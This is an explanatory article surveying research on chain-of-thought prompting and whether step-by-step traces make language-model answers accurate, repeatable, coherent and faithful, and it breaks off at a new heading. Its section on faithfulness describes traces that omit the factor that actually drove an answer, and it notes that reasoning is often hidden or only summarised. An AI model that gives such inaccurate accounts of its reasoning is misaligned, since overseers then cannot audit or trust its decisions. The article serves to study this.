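# Chain-of-thought prompting and consistent reasoning: what step-by-step answers show and how to validate them

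## What is chain-of-thought prompting, and what could "consistent reasoning" mean?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* to raise scores on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. They also hoped the steps would offer "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but said that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question. People have since used the technique in medicine, law and other fields where someone may have to defend a decision afterwards. They often hope that a model that writes out its steps will treat similar cases alike, and that the steps will show a reader why it decided as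 it did.

The steps in general go by the name *chain of thought*. A *trace* is the text of one particular chain.

### How a prompt changes the answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model then picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a recursion in which each new token is a function of the prompt and everything the model has generated since. The model's earlier output therefore becomes input, just like the question.

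Wei and colleagues used this by putting worked examples in the prompt. A conventional prompt might include a question about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, followed by only the answer, 11. In their version, the example answer first works through the sum (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), and the model then imitates this format on a new question. One new question was about a cafeteria that starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 with the conventional prompt, but with the worked example it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. The benefit appeared only once models reached around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Smaller models wrote chains of reasoning that were "fluent but illogical".

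Chain-of-thought prompting can also work without examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. They then gave the model the question and its own text, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the answer from what it wrote next. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7%.

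Their two-stage procedure makes the structure easy to write down. Let x be the prompt, c the trace and a the answer. The model produces

c ~ p(c | x), and then a ~ p(a | x, c),

where "~" means "a random draw from". The probability of ending on a given answer is the sum of p(c | x) · p(a | x, c) over every trace the model might write.

Intermediate steps can make answers more consistent, but they also add a source of variation. Under random decoding, the same question can yield different traces, and different traces can lead to different answers. Greedy decoding, which Kojima and colleagues used, removes this randomness for an identical prompt, but rewording the prompt changes x and can still change the answer. The formula also leaves open how much the trace c affects the answer a. Since p(a | x, c) is conditioned on x as well as c, the answer could depend on x alone.

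### Why steps might make answers steadier

One reason for optimism is that writing out steps lets a model do more serial computation. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes how a transformer does vast amounts of work in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence, except when it writes a chain of thought. Without one, the model's depth limits how many operations it can carry out one after another. Li and colleagues proved that with T intermediate tokens, a transformer of fixed depth and modest width can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can compute.

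He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ceiling of a Task* by training small transformers to multiply long lists of elements from a mathematical group. In the hardest case of this task, no fixed number of passes does better than guessing once the list is long enough. Models that wrote down the running product after each element solved lists of every length up to 128. When the researchers erased this trace before the models answered, accuracy fell to chance.

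The other reason is that the model can use a trace as a notepad. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) calls each intermediate token "a kind of recurrent state". Once the model has written "3 apples", it can use that to produce every later token. Wei and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it extra tokens but no content. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. Both did about as well as writing no steps, so the gain came from content the model could use for its answer. In open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, He and colleagues found the same dependence. Erasing the trace on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 0.52 to 0.82 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Shuffling the trace's tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing it, but shuffling its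 sentences didn't lower accuracy.

It is reasonable to hope that chain-of-thought prompting makes decisions more consistent. The same case can be worded in many ways, but if the model first writes down the relevant findings, its last step should work from the same short list each time. The theorems don't establish this, because they concern what a model *can* compute. A model with enough room to apply a rule correctly may still apply it differently on different occasions. He and colleagues also point out that none of their results requires the trace to be faithful or even readable, so a trace can be necessary for the answer and still be a poor description of how the model reached it.

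### From a prompt to a default

Users originally had to ask models for step-by-step output, but developers now train reasoning models to write a long trace before answering. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, and OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* describes the series as trained "to think longer and harder". DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published its training method. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the attempts that reach the correct answer. In the simplest form of this method, the reward depends only on the final answer, so it does not directly encourage an accurate trace. By mid-2026, Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* described reasoning models as a standard part of new releases.

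The prompt "think step by step" is now much less useful. According to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*, OpenAI told users of its o-series models to avoid it because the models already think that way. On several current models, users cannot turn this behaviour off. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that reject a request to disable it, OpenAI does not accept a reasoning effort of "none" for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google Cloud documents the same restriction for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

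This matters to anyone who wants to inspect the steps, because they are mostly hidden. OpenAI's interface does not show the reasoning tokens, and Anthropic's returns at most a summary written by a different model. A customer who uses that summary to audit a decision sees only the second model's account of the original trace.

### Five properties and one benefit rule

"Consistent reasoning" runs together several things that can come apart, and a small rule is enough to separate them. A benefit is due if the applicant is resident, has an income below 20,000, and is either 65 or older or disabled:

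due = resident AND (income < 20,000) AND (age ≥ 65 OR disabled).

Ruth is resident, 67, not disabled, and has an income of 18,500. The benefit is due.

The rule takes two comparisons and a few ANDs and ORs, and its serial depth doesn't grow with the length of the applicant's file, so a single pass can in principle compute it. The serial-computation argument therefore gives little reason to expect steps to help here. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) derives a general prediction that steps should not help on tasks of low serial depth, and may even hurt, because the extra tokens add noise. A rule under which each month's entitlement depends on the month before could be different. In Ruth's case, the remaining reason steps might help is that they can serve as a notepad.

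**Repeatability** means giving the same answer when someone asks the same question again, or rewords it without changing its meaning. Suppose the model finds the benefit due when the file describes Ruth as "67 years old". A clerk changes this to "born 67 years ago", and the model now writes: *Ruth is resident and her income is 18,500, but she has no disability. Not due.* The model has left out the age condition and changed its answer, though the file still means the same thing.

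**Coherence** means that the answers to different questions could all be true together or, where the questions call for choices, that someone could choose them all together. Suppose a model is asked repeatedly whether Ruth should get the benefit, and answers "yes" every time. It is also asked repeatedly whether she meets the age-or-disability condition, and every time it writes: *Ruth is not disabled, so she does not meet the condition.* The model's answers are repeatable but not coherent, because under the rule they cannot both be right.

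**Faithfulness** is the degree to which a trace describes the factors that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a trace as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combine, and breaks this standard down into four requirements. Suppose Ruth's file also contains a caseworker's note, "looks eligible to me", and the model writes: *Ruth is resident, 18,500 is below 20,000, and 67 is over 65. Due.* Every statement is true and the conclusion follows. But if deleting the note flips the answer to "not due", the answer depended on the note, which the trace doesn't mention. Rereading the trace would not reveal this, because the defect is in how the text relates to the computation.

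**Plausibility** is the degree to which a trace convinces a reader, so it depends on who is reading. The trace *res 1; 185<200; D0 A1; ok* records every check correctly but doesn't convince most readers, though it might convince a programmer.

**Normative correctness** means conformity to the standard that governs the task, here the text of the rule. Omar is 40, resident and disabled, with an income of 45,000. The model writes: *The benefit is for residents aged 65 or older on low incomes, and for disabled people. Omar is disabled, so it is due.* This reads well but is wrong, because the model has grouped the conditions incorrectly and the income limit applies to disabled applicants too. A model that misreads the rule this way for everybody still gets Ruth's case right, and it can be repeatable. Its answers are consistent with one another under its own reading. Its trace may also be entirely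 faithful, since Barez and colleagues allow that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

### What a consistency test looks like

Repeatability and coherence have a common form. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who argue that developers should train models for consistency directly, define it through two relations. R is a relation between inputs, such as "these two prompts mean the same". S is a relation between outputs, such as "these two answers agree". The test is that whenever R holds between the inputs, S must hold between the outputs:

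φ(x₁…xₙ, y₁…yₙ) = 1[R(x₁…xₙ) → S(y₁…yₙ)] − 1.

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so φ is 0 for a pass and −1 for a violation. Inputs that are not related by R pass automatically.

An *invariance* means that a change g to the input should leave the output the same: f(g(x)) = f(x). Examples are rewriting "67 years old" as "born 67 years ago" and raising Ruth's age from 67 to 80, which changes the facts but cannot change the verdict. An *equivariance* means that the output should change in a matching way: f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)). If g turns "Is the benefit due?" into "Should the office refuse the benefit?", then g′ swaps yes and no. If g sets the applicant's income to 21,500, then g′ changes either verdict to "not due". A test can also cover more than two questions. If we ask separately about residence, income, and age or disability, and then ask for the verdict,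 the verdict should be "yes" exactly when the other three answers are.

Because outputs are random draws, a tester has to average φ over many of them and compare that average with a baseline. Suppose a model answers "due" 90% of the time under each of two wordings, independently. The two answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so φ averages −0.18. Asking the same wording twice also gives an average of −0.18, so a tester without that baseline would mistake sampling noise for an effect of the rewording.

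How much a pass shows depends on the choice of S. Omar's model passes the rewording test and the refusal question, since both rely only on the meaning of the words. It fails when the tester sets a disabled applicant's income to 21,500, because that test takes the income limit from the rule and so checks a little correctness as well as consistency. However, Pres and colleagues warn of degenerate solutions that satisfy a consistency measure with useless outputs. A model that refuses every applicant, including Ruth, is one example, and it passes even the income test, along with the rewording, age and refusal tests.

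## Does asking for steps make answers more accurate and more repeatable?

Asking for steps makes language models much more accurate at mathematics and formal logic. On most other tasks the gain is small, and on a few tasks accuracy falls. There is less evidence on whether asking for steps also makes answers more repeatable.

### Where steps raise accuracy

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) conducted the broadest survey of the older evidence, *To CoT or not to CoT?* They went through all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompts with prompts for a direct answer. Step-by-step prompts raised the average score by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), by 12.3 points on mathematics and by 6.9 points on logical reasoning. On all other kinds of task together, the average was 56.1 without steps and 56.8 with them.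 The researchers don't consider even that small difference an improvement, because writing steps uses extra computation that could have produced several direct answers.

They then tested 14 models themselves on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. One dataset was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. As much as 95% of the gain from steps there came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. The steps mostly helped models carry out a calculation once they had set it up, and a conventional solver did that part better.

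Deciding whether Ruth is due her benefit is not quite mathematics. Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic to the degree that it maps onto an agreed formal system. Their closest match to Ruth's case is a set of murder mysteries in which the culprit is whoever had motive, means and opportunity, and the model has to work out from a story whether each condition holds. Asking for steps gave moderate gains on these mysteries. Applying a three-condition rule needs very little serial computation, so the steps seem to have helped more as a notepad than as extra computation.

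Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, went looking for tasks on which steps do harm. They started from psychology experiments in which people do worse when they put their thinking into words, and found three tasks where models did worse too:

- **Hidden grammars.** The model saw 15 strings of letters that a hidden set of rules had generated, and had to say whether a new string followed the same rules. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% with steps. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored 57.7% on a sample where GPT-4o scored 94.0% by answering directly (though these are two different models). Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nothing.
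- **Faces.** The model had to pick out a person it had just seen from five similar faces. All six models did worse with steps, five of them by a statistically significant margin.
- **Labels with exceptions.** The model had to learn a yes/no label for each of ten vehicles, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, and each vehicle's unique colour identified it completely. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it wrote steps.

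In the vehicle task, the correct labels were already in the conversation after the first pass. Liu and colleagues think that writing steps biased the model towards a feature that looked like a general rule over those labels. That could matter for administrative decisions, where the guidance often has exceptions that follow no general rule.

Thinking in words also makes people worse at three other tested tasks, but asking models for steps didn't consistently hurt their performance on these. One task was choosing the best of four apartments from long lists of features. With steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 50% to 62% on the closest choices, probably because the task is mainly adding up many small scores, and a model can reread the whole list.

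### What newer models show

All of these results are now dated. Sprague et al. and Liu et al. mostly tested models that wrote out steps only when prompted to. Many newer studies instead compare a reasoning model's answers with its thinking setting on and off.

The old pattern still partly holds. According to *Post-Reasoning* (2026), an earlier benchmark, OptimalThinkingBench, shows that extra reasoning generally helps with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. The same benchmark includes 72 domains where thinking brings little or no benefit. However, extra reasoning no longer reliably helps with logic. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models beat ordinary ones on four of six benchmarks but lost on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning. The paper attributes this to the test mainly rewarding pattern recognition.

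Results on tasks that call for judgement are more mixed:

- When models had to label complex emotions in text, thinking helped in 12 of 14 comparisons, but *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) reports mixed results for simpler sentiment labels.
- In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models predicted how individual people had answered a survey. Thinking changed accuracy by at most 2 points, and Qwen 3 took 21 times as long per prediction.
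- On commonsense puzzles, *BrainBench* (2026) found that thinking helped with questions about social intent. It hurt on some trick questions, where the model's first answer was sometimes right and it then talked itself out of it.
- On questions about what other people believe, long deliberation went together with failure and moderate reasoning did best, according to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026).
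- On tasks about single characters, such as checking for palindromes, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that thinking could lower the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B.

Some errors arise before the reasoning trace begins. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models judge the reliability of sources and found that three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B treated specious numbers much like plausible ones, whether thinking was on or off. A caseworker who hopes that a reasoning model will detect an implausible income figure should test for that separately.

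Researchers also haven't settled why thinking helps when it does. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* attributes the improvement to fewer errors on some benchmarks and better recovery from errors on others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated the chance of success at each step of a response. With thinking, the share of responses that had a high chance from the first step rose from 24% to 61%, and few responses started with a low chance and then recovered. The two findings are compatible, because a model that reliably corrects its errors has a good chance of success even while it is making one. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as traces get longer.

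### Why accuracy and repeatability come apart

The earlier sum for a model that answers "due" 90% of the time works for any yes/no question. If a model gives the correct answer with probability p on each independent run, the chance that two runs agree is

P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)².

This is 0.82 for p = 0.9, as before, and also for p = 0.1, so a model that is wrong about Ruth 90% of the time is as repeatable as one that is right 90% of the time.

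Asking for steps can make answers more accurate but less repeatable. If steps raise p, the probability of a correct answer to a yes/no question, from 0.1 to 0.5, the model is right five times as often, but the probability that two runs agree falls from 0.82 to 0.5. Steps make yes/no answers more repeatable only if they move p further from 0.5, in either direction.

A test score is even weaker evidence of repeatability, because it averages over many questions. A model that scores 90% might have a 90% chance of getting each question right, so that two runs agree on 82% of the questions on average. It could also get the same 90% of questions right every time, so that two runs agree on everything. Average accuracy m determines only the minimum average agreement, m² + (1 − m)², so measuring repeatability requires running the model more than once.

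### Thirty runs of the same prompt

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) compared ten strategies for getting an answer from one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Separately, they compared twelve reasoning models, each given a plain prompt. They ran every setup 30 times, using six sets of tasks that included arithmetic puzzles, programming, science questions and sonnets. They measured the average score and "run noise", which is how much a system's score on the same tasks varies from run to run, rescaled so that different tasks are comparable.

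Asking GPT-4.1 Nano for steps made its answers more accurate and more repeatable. The average score rose from 0.13 for direct answers to 0.28 with steps, and run noise fell from 3.9 to 2.7. This is the most direct evidence that a step-by-step prompt can make a model's answers more repeatable, but it comes from one small model.

The other strategies show that the two measures are only loosely connected. One of them searches a tree of partial solutions, following each branch to its end before trying the next. It had the lowest score, 0.09, but its run noise of 1.8 was well below that of plain steps, so its results were consistently poor.

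Long reasoning traces do not guarantee consistent results either. Of the twelve models, Qwen3 235B Thinking and DeepSeek R1 had the most run noise (3.9 and 3.4) and the lowest scores. Gemini 3 Flash had the least run noise (0.6) and the highest score. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort on three models, the models used more tokens, but quality did not reliably improve and the variation did not shrink.

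Potatmitis and colleagues found that scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, and in several cases more. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. People often set it to zero to reduce variation, because zero means greedy decoding, which in principle gives the same text for the same prompt every time.

They did not establish why. They name some candidates for future work:

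- Providers process several customers' requests together in a batch, which can change how the hardware rounds numbers.
- Other parts of a provider's infrastructure may not behave identically each time.
- Some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and the choice of sub-networks may vary.
- Some of the strategies make random choices of their own.

Clearer prompts and better software for extracting the answer raised average scores but left the spread unchanged. For search strategies on an arithmetic puzzle, replacing the model's own estimates of how promising partial solutions were with perfect ones raised scores and narrowed the spread, so noise in those estimates was one source of the variation in that setting.

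Run noise describes variation in scores, but a model's score can stay the same while its individual answers change. If a model gets Ruth's case right and Omar's wrong on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday, its score is the same on both days. An office that has to treat Ruth and Omar consistently needs to look at individual cases.

### The same question in other words

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked at individual cases in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They used GPT-4.1-mini to reword questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They discarded rewordings that were too close to the original, and used two automatic checks to discard those that changed the meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that both questions had the same meaning in 92–98% of cases. The team gave the questions to 13 models, using deterministic decoding.

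Average accuracy usually changed by 5 points or less, but the answers to individual questions changed a lot. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on the original wordings and also 16.9% when each question was scored by its most common result across all wordings. Yet these two results differed for 23% of the questions. The overall scores matched because the gains and losses cancelled out.

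Stronger models did better but still sometimes failed. GPT-4.1 scored 94% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and its result on the original wording matched its most common result across wordings for 97% of the questions. But for 15% of the questions, at least one rewording changed whether its answer was right.

To isolate the effect of thinking, the researchers ran six Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with thinking on and off. Averaged over the four benchmarks, thinking raised accuracy and made results more stable across wordings. Larger models were also more stable. Even with thinking on, results still varied considerably.

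This is reasonably good evidence that traces help a model give the same answer when a question is reworded, at least for small models on questions with a definite answer. The researchers attribute the remaining variation to wording because they decoded deterministically. ReasonBENCH gives a reason for caution, at least for models that run on a provider's servers. If the same prompt can give different results at temperature zero, some of the apparent effect of rewording may be variation between runs.

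### Moral verdicts with thinking off and on

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested consistency on moral questions, which have no answer key, unlike factual and mathematical ones. He gave five models 100 moral scenarios, asking about each three times with thinking off and three times with it on. Each time, the model had to give a yes/no verdict and name the ethical framework it was using, such as utilitarianism (judging by consequences) or deontology (judging by duties).

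The scenarios included ten pairs that told the same story in different words, and ten triplets that told the same story about people who differed in a characteristic such as race, religion, age or occupation.

| Model | Mean reasoning tokens per call | Reworded pairs with matching verdicts, off → on (of 10) | Demographic triplets with differing verdicts, off → on (of 10) | Verdicts that changed with thinking | Framework labels that changed |
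|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 10 → 9 | 1 → 1 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 9 → 9 | 2 → 1 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 9 → 9 | 1 → 1 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 10 → 9 | 3 → 1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 10 → 10 | 2 → 1 | 9% | 15% |

Rewording rarely changed a verdict, and thinking did not help. Across all five models, 48 of 50 pairs matched with thinking off and 46 of 50 with it on. Thinking does seem to have helped with the demographic triplets, where verdicts differed in 9 of 50 with it off and 5 of 50 with it on. Madur concludes that turning thinking on is a defensible default where fairness matters, but this conclusion rests on very few cases, since GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each improved by only one triplet. The measure also doesn't show which group got the harsher verdict.

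In every model, thinking changed the framework label more often than the verdict. Someone who reads only the stated justification might therefore think the model had changed its approach, even when its decision was the same. But answers also varied across three identical calls. The label differed on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and setting, and the verdict differed on 0 to 7. The changes Madur attributes to thinking are about as large, even though he compared majority votes, which should remove some of the noise.

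Madur also looked separately at the 21 scenarios on which the models disagreed with thinking off. With thinking on, the average number of model pairs that agreed on these rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. He treats this as only suggestive, because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons he made. Agreement would also tend to rise on any second try, with or without thinking, because these scenarios were selected for disagreement on the first. For the same reason, agreement should fall on the 79 scenarios where all the models had agreed, and one model did disagree with the rest on four of them.

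The thinking setting also means very different things for different models. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call, about the length of one sentence, so its stability may only reflect how little extra thinking it did. Qwen3.5 used 80 times as many tokens. Gemini still did a minimal amount of thinking in the "off" condition.

### The same question in another language

Translating a question is an extreme way of rewording it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on exam questions in 15 languages and on grade-school mathematics in 11. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 got 78% of the exam questions right in English, 38% in Swahili and 28% in Yoruba.

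The models mostly reasoned in English, even when prompted to use the language of the question. Starting the trace with a phrase in that language could make them switch, but it often made the answers worse. When Qwen3-14B was only prompted to think in Swahili, it wrote 2% of its trace in Swahili and got 48% of the questions right. With the inserted phrase, it wrote 96% in Swahili and got 24% right. A claimant who wants to read the reasoning in her own language may therefore get a less accurate decision.

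Zhao and colleagues measured consistency between two languages as the number of questions the model got right in both, divided by the number it got right in at least one. Related languages such as English and German scored high. But this measure mixes accuracy with repeatability, because giving the same wrong answer in both languages doesn't count as consistent. The model got 78% right in English and 28% in Yoruba, so its consistency score for that pair cannot exceed 0.28 / 0.78 = 0.36, however similar its wrong answers are.

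The team also swapped traces between languages. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 a mathematics question in one language and a trace it had written for the same question in another, and asked for the final answer. Accuracy on the Chinese questions was only 40% with Telugu traces, while accuracy on the Telugu questions rose to 87% with Chinese traces. Much of the difference in accuracy between languages therefore comes from the quality of the traces.

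A good trace reduces the influence of a question's wording on the answer but doesn't remove it. Given the same traces from Swahili, the model got 33% of the questions right when they were in English and 26% when they were in Swahili. In the notation p(a | x, c), the answer a still depended on the prompt x after the model had written the trace c.

### Majority voting

If single runs vary, one remedy is to run the model several times and take the most common answer, a method called *self-consistency*. The model writes several traces at a temperature above zero, and software extracts and counts only the final answers. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) recounts early results in which voting over 40 traces raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

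For a yes/no question and five independent samples, the majority is right when at least three samples are right:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

This gives 84% when p = 0.7, so voting improves accuracy, but 32% when p = 0.4, so voting reduces it. More samples strengthen both effects. With 21 samples at p = 0.4, the majority is right only 17% of the time.

Voting makes answers more repeatable in both cases. At p = 0.7, the chance that two separate decisions agree rises from 58% with single samples to 73% with five-sample votes. At p = 0.4, it rises from 52% to 57% with five samples and 71% with 21. In the second case, an office that judged its system only by repeatability would see steady improvement while the decisions got worse. If the model usually misreads the income limit for disabled applicants, voting will make it wrongly deny or grant benefits more consistently.

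Voting across samples works better for arithmetic problems than for yes/no decisions. When there are many possible wrong answers, the errors may scatter, and a correct answer that appears in 40% of the samples can still be the most common one. In a yes/no decision, all the wrong samples give the same answer, so the correct one has to appear in more than half of the samples to win.

In ReasonBENCH, voting on GPT-4.1 Nano scored lower than a single trace (0.23 against 0.28) and had the highest run noise of all ten strategies (8.1), although the formula predicts steadier answers. One possible reason is that some of the tasks, such as writing a sonnet or a program, don't have a short answer that software can easily count. Faghih and colleagues instead took a vote over rewordings of a question. The majority answer was usually slightly less accurate than the answer to the original wording, and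 never more than 4 points better.

Mehta tested voting on four recent models with 100 GSM8K problems. He also asked each model for the answer with no steps, and counted a trace as "faithful" if its answer differed from that direct answer.

| Model | Accuracy with 1 / 5 / 20 samples | "Faithfulness" with 1 / 5 / 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% / 90% / 86% | 0.54 / 0.51 / 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% / 74.3% / 74.3% | 0.27 / 0.89 / 0.66 |
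| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% / 86% / 83% | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% / 99% / 98% | 0.44 / 0.48 / 0.54 |

GPT-5.2's gain at five samples is the only statistically significant change in accuracy (p = 0.031), and one such result among eight comparisons is not very surprising. With 20 samples, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5.2's 22 earlier failures but made 10 of its 78 earlier successes wrong. Mehta gives an example of a correct answer lost to voting, in which someone earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. A single trace gave the correct answer, $10. The five samples gave 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10, so the majority answer was $12.

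Claude Opus 4.5's loss of accuracy is well within chance, so it is weak evidence for Mehta's suggestion that the model "overthinks". The baseline is also suspiciously low, since the much older GPT-4o scored 94% on GSM8K in Faghih and colleagues' study. Mehta capped responses at 1,024 tokens and, when other patterns failed, took the last number in the text as the answer. Either choice could have lowered a model's score. Some of Claude's results are also probably missing, because a score of 74.3% isn't possible on 100 problems.

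A more basic problem is that the faithfulness measure records only whether the steps changed the answer, not whether the trace describes what produced it. Voting chooses among traces without affecting how the model writes them, so five traces from the same model on the same problems should be as "faithful" on average as one. For three of the models, the figures at five samples are close to those at one. Claude's figure jumps from 0.27 to 0.89, which is more likely a fault in the measurement than an effect of voting.

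## Do step-by-step answers to different questions fit together?

As in the benefit example, a model choosing between people can answer each question the same way every time and still contradict itself across questions. Suppose an office can make only one home visit this week, and it asks a model which of two applicants needs the visit more. However often the office asks, the model picks Ruth over Omar, Omar over Lena, and Lena over Ruth, so no ranking of the three applicants agrees with all its answers.

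Step-by-step answers can each seem sensible and still not fit together. A model might favor Ruth over Omar because she is older, Omar over Lena because he is poorer, and Lena over Ruth because her health is worse. Each reason is sensible, but each answer uses a different standard, and a reader who sees only one answer at a time can't notice.

### What coherent choices require

Choices like these often have no answer key, so researchers test whether the choices fit together. The usual standard is four axioms from expected utility theory, which economists use to describe rational choice under risk. The options can be certain outcomes or gambles.

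- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. It never finds them impossible to compare.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain. So no outcome is so good or so bad that changing the odds could never make up for it.
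- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. If $30 beats $20, then a 67% chance of $30 beats a 67% chance of $20 when the other 33% pays $10 either way.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it gave every outcome a number, its utility, and picked the option with the highest average utility. The axioms don't determine what the numbers should be, so a cautious agent and a bold one can both satisfy them.

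The best-known practical argument for transitivity is the *money pump*. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and $1, then B for C and $1, then A for B and $1. The agent has A again but is $3 poorer, and it would accept the first trade again. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, warn that a counterparty could take money this way from anyone who lets a model with intransitive preferences trade for them.

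The home-visit office has a similar problem, even without a trader. If it compares two applicants and then compares the winner with the third, the applicant it leaves until last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the questions decides who gets the visit.

### Thinking and the four axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on all four axioms:

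- For completeness, they gave each pair of options in both orders, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow. A model failed if it declined to compare them or if its choice depended on the order.
- For transitivity, they asked about three options in pairs. One set contained a lie that saves a life, a truth that costs a life, and a silence that costs a life.
- For continuity, they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of 5. The model's choice should switch only once.
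- For independence, they checked whether adding the same third outcome to both options reversed the model's choice.

Models with thinking on complied more often than those without it, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that using non-thinking models for economic decisions is "fundamentally ungrounded".

But better arithmetic may explain part of this result. In the continuity and independence tests, the model was instructed to maximise its monetary gain. If p is the chance of getting $30, the gamble is worth 10 + 20p dollars on average, so a model that follows the instruction should switch at p = 0.5. These tests have right answers, and written steps were already known to help with calculations. The completeness and transitivity tests often didn't specify a goal, so they are better evidence about whether a model's preferences are consistent.

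Thinking also pushed models towards choosing whatever paid most on average, even without instructions to do so. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a sure amount or a chance at a larger one. With thinking on, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff overtook the sure amount. Non-thinking models often barely responded to the difference. Maximising the average is not the only coherent attitude to risk. A pensioner who prefers a certain $50 to a 60% chance of $90 violates no axiom, although a model that maximises the average would take the gamble, which pays $54 on average.

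Qwen3-4B still gave lower prices as a seller than as a buyer when asked to price the same object in separate prompts. People usually do the opposite. A model can price this way and still score well on the axiom tests. In principle, a trader could buy the object from the model at its low selling price and sell it back at its higher buying price, which is a money pump with a single object.

The researchers then tried to influence the choices with emotions. They either prompted the model to pretend to feel an emotion, such as fear, or added a pattern associated with that emotion directly to the model's internal activations. Both methods slightly lowered axiom compliance, but the prompts drastically changed the choices themselves. Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when given a fear prompt, whatever the odds, and gambled more when given an anger prompt, even when the gamble paid less on average. Changing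 the activations had smaller and less reliable effects, which looked more like the effects of emotions on people.

The traces suggest why thinking made models easier to influence. A model with a fear prompt reasoned that a frightened person would want the safe option, so it should choose that. Without thinking, steering changed little beyond the tone on many tasks. The written steps gave the model a way to apply an irrelevant premise to its decisions. However, the prompts explicitly asked the model to play someone with that emotion, so it may simply have been following instructions. A letter from a frightened person in a case file is a weaker cue, and its effect would need to be tested separately.

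### Coherent choices without any steps

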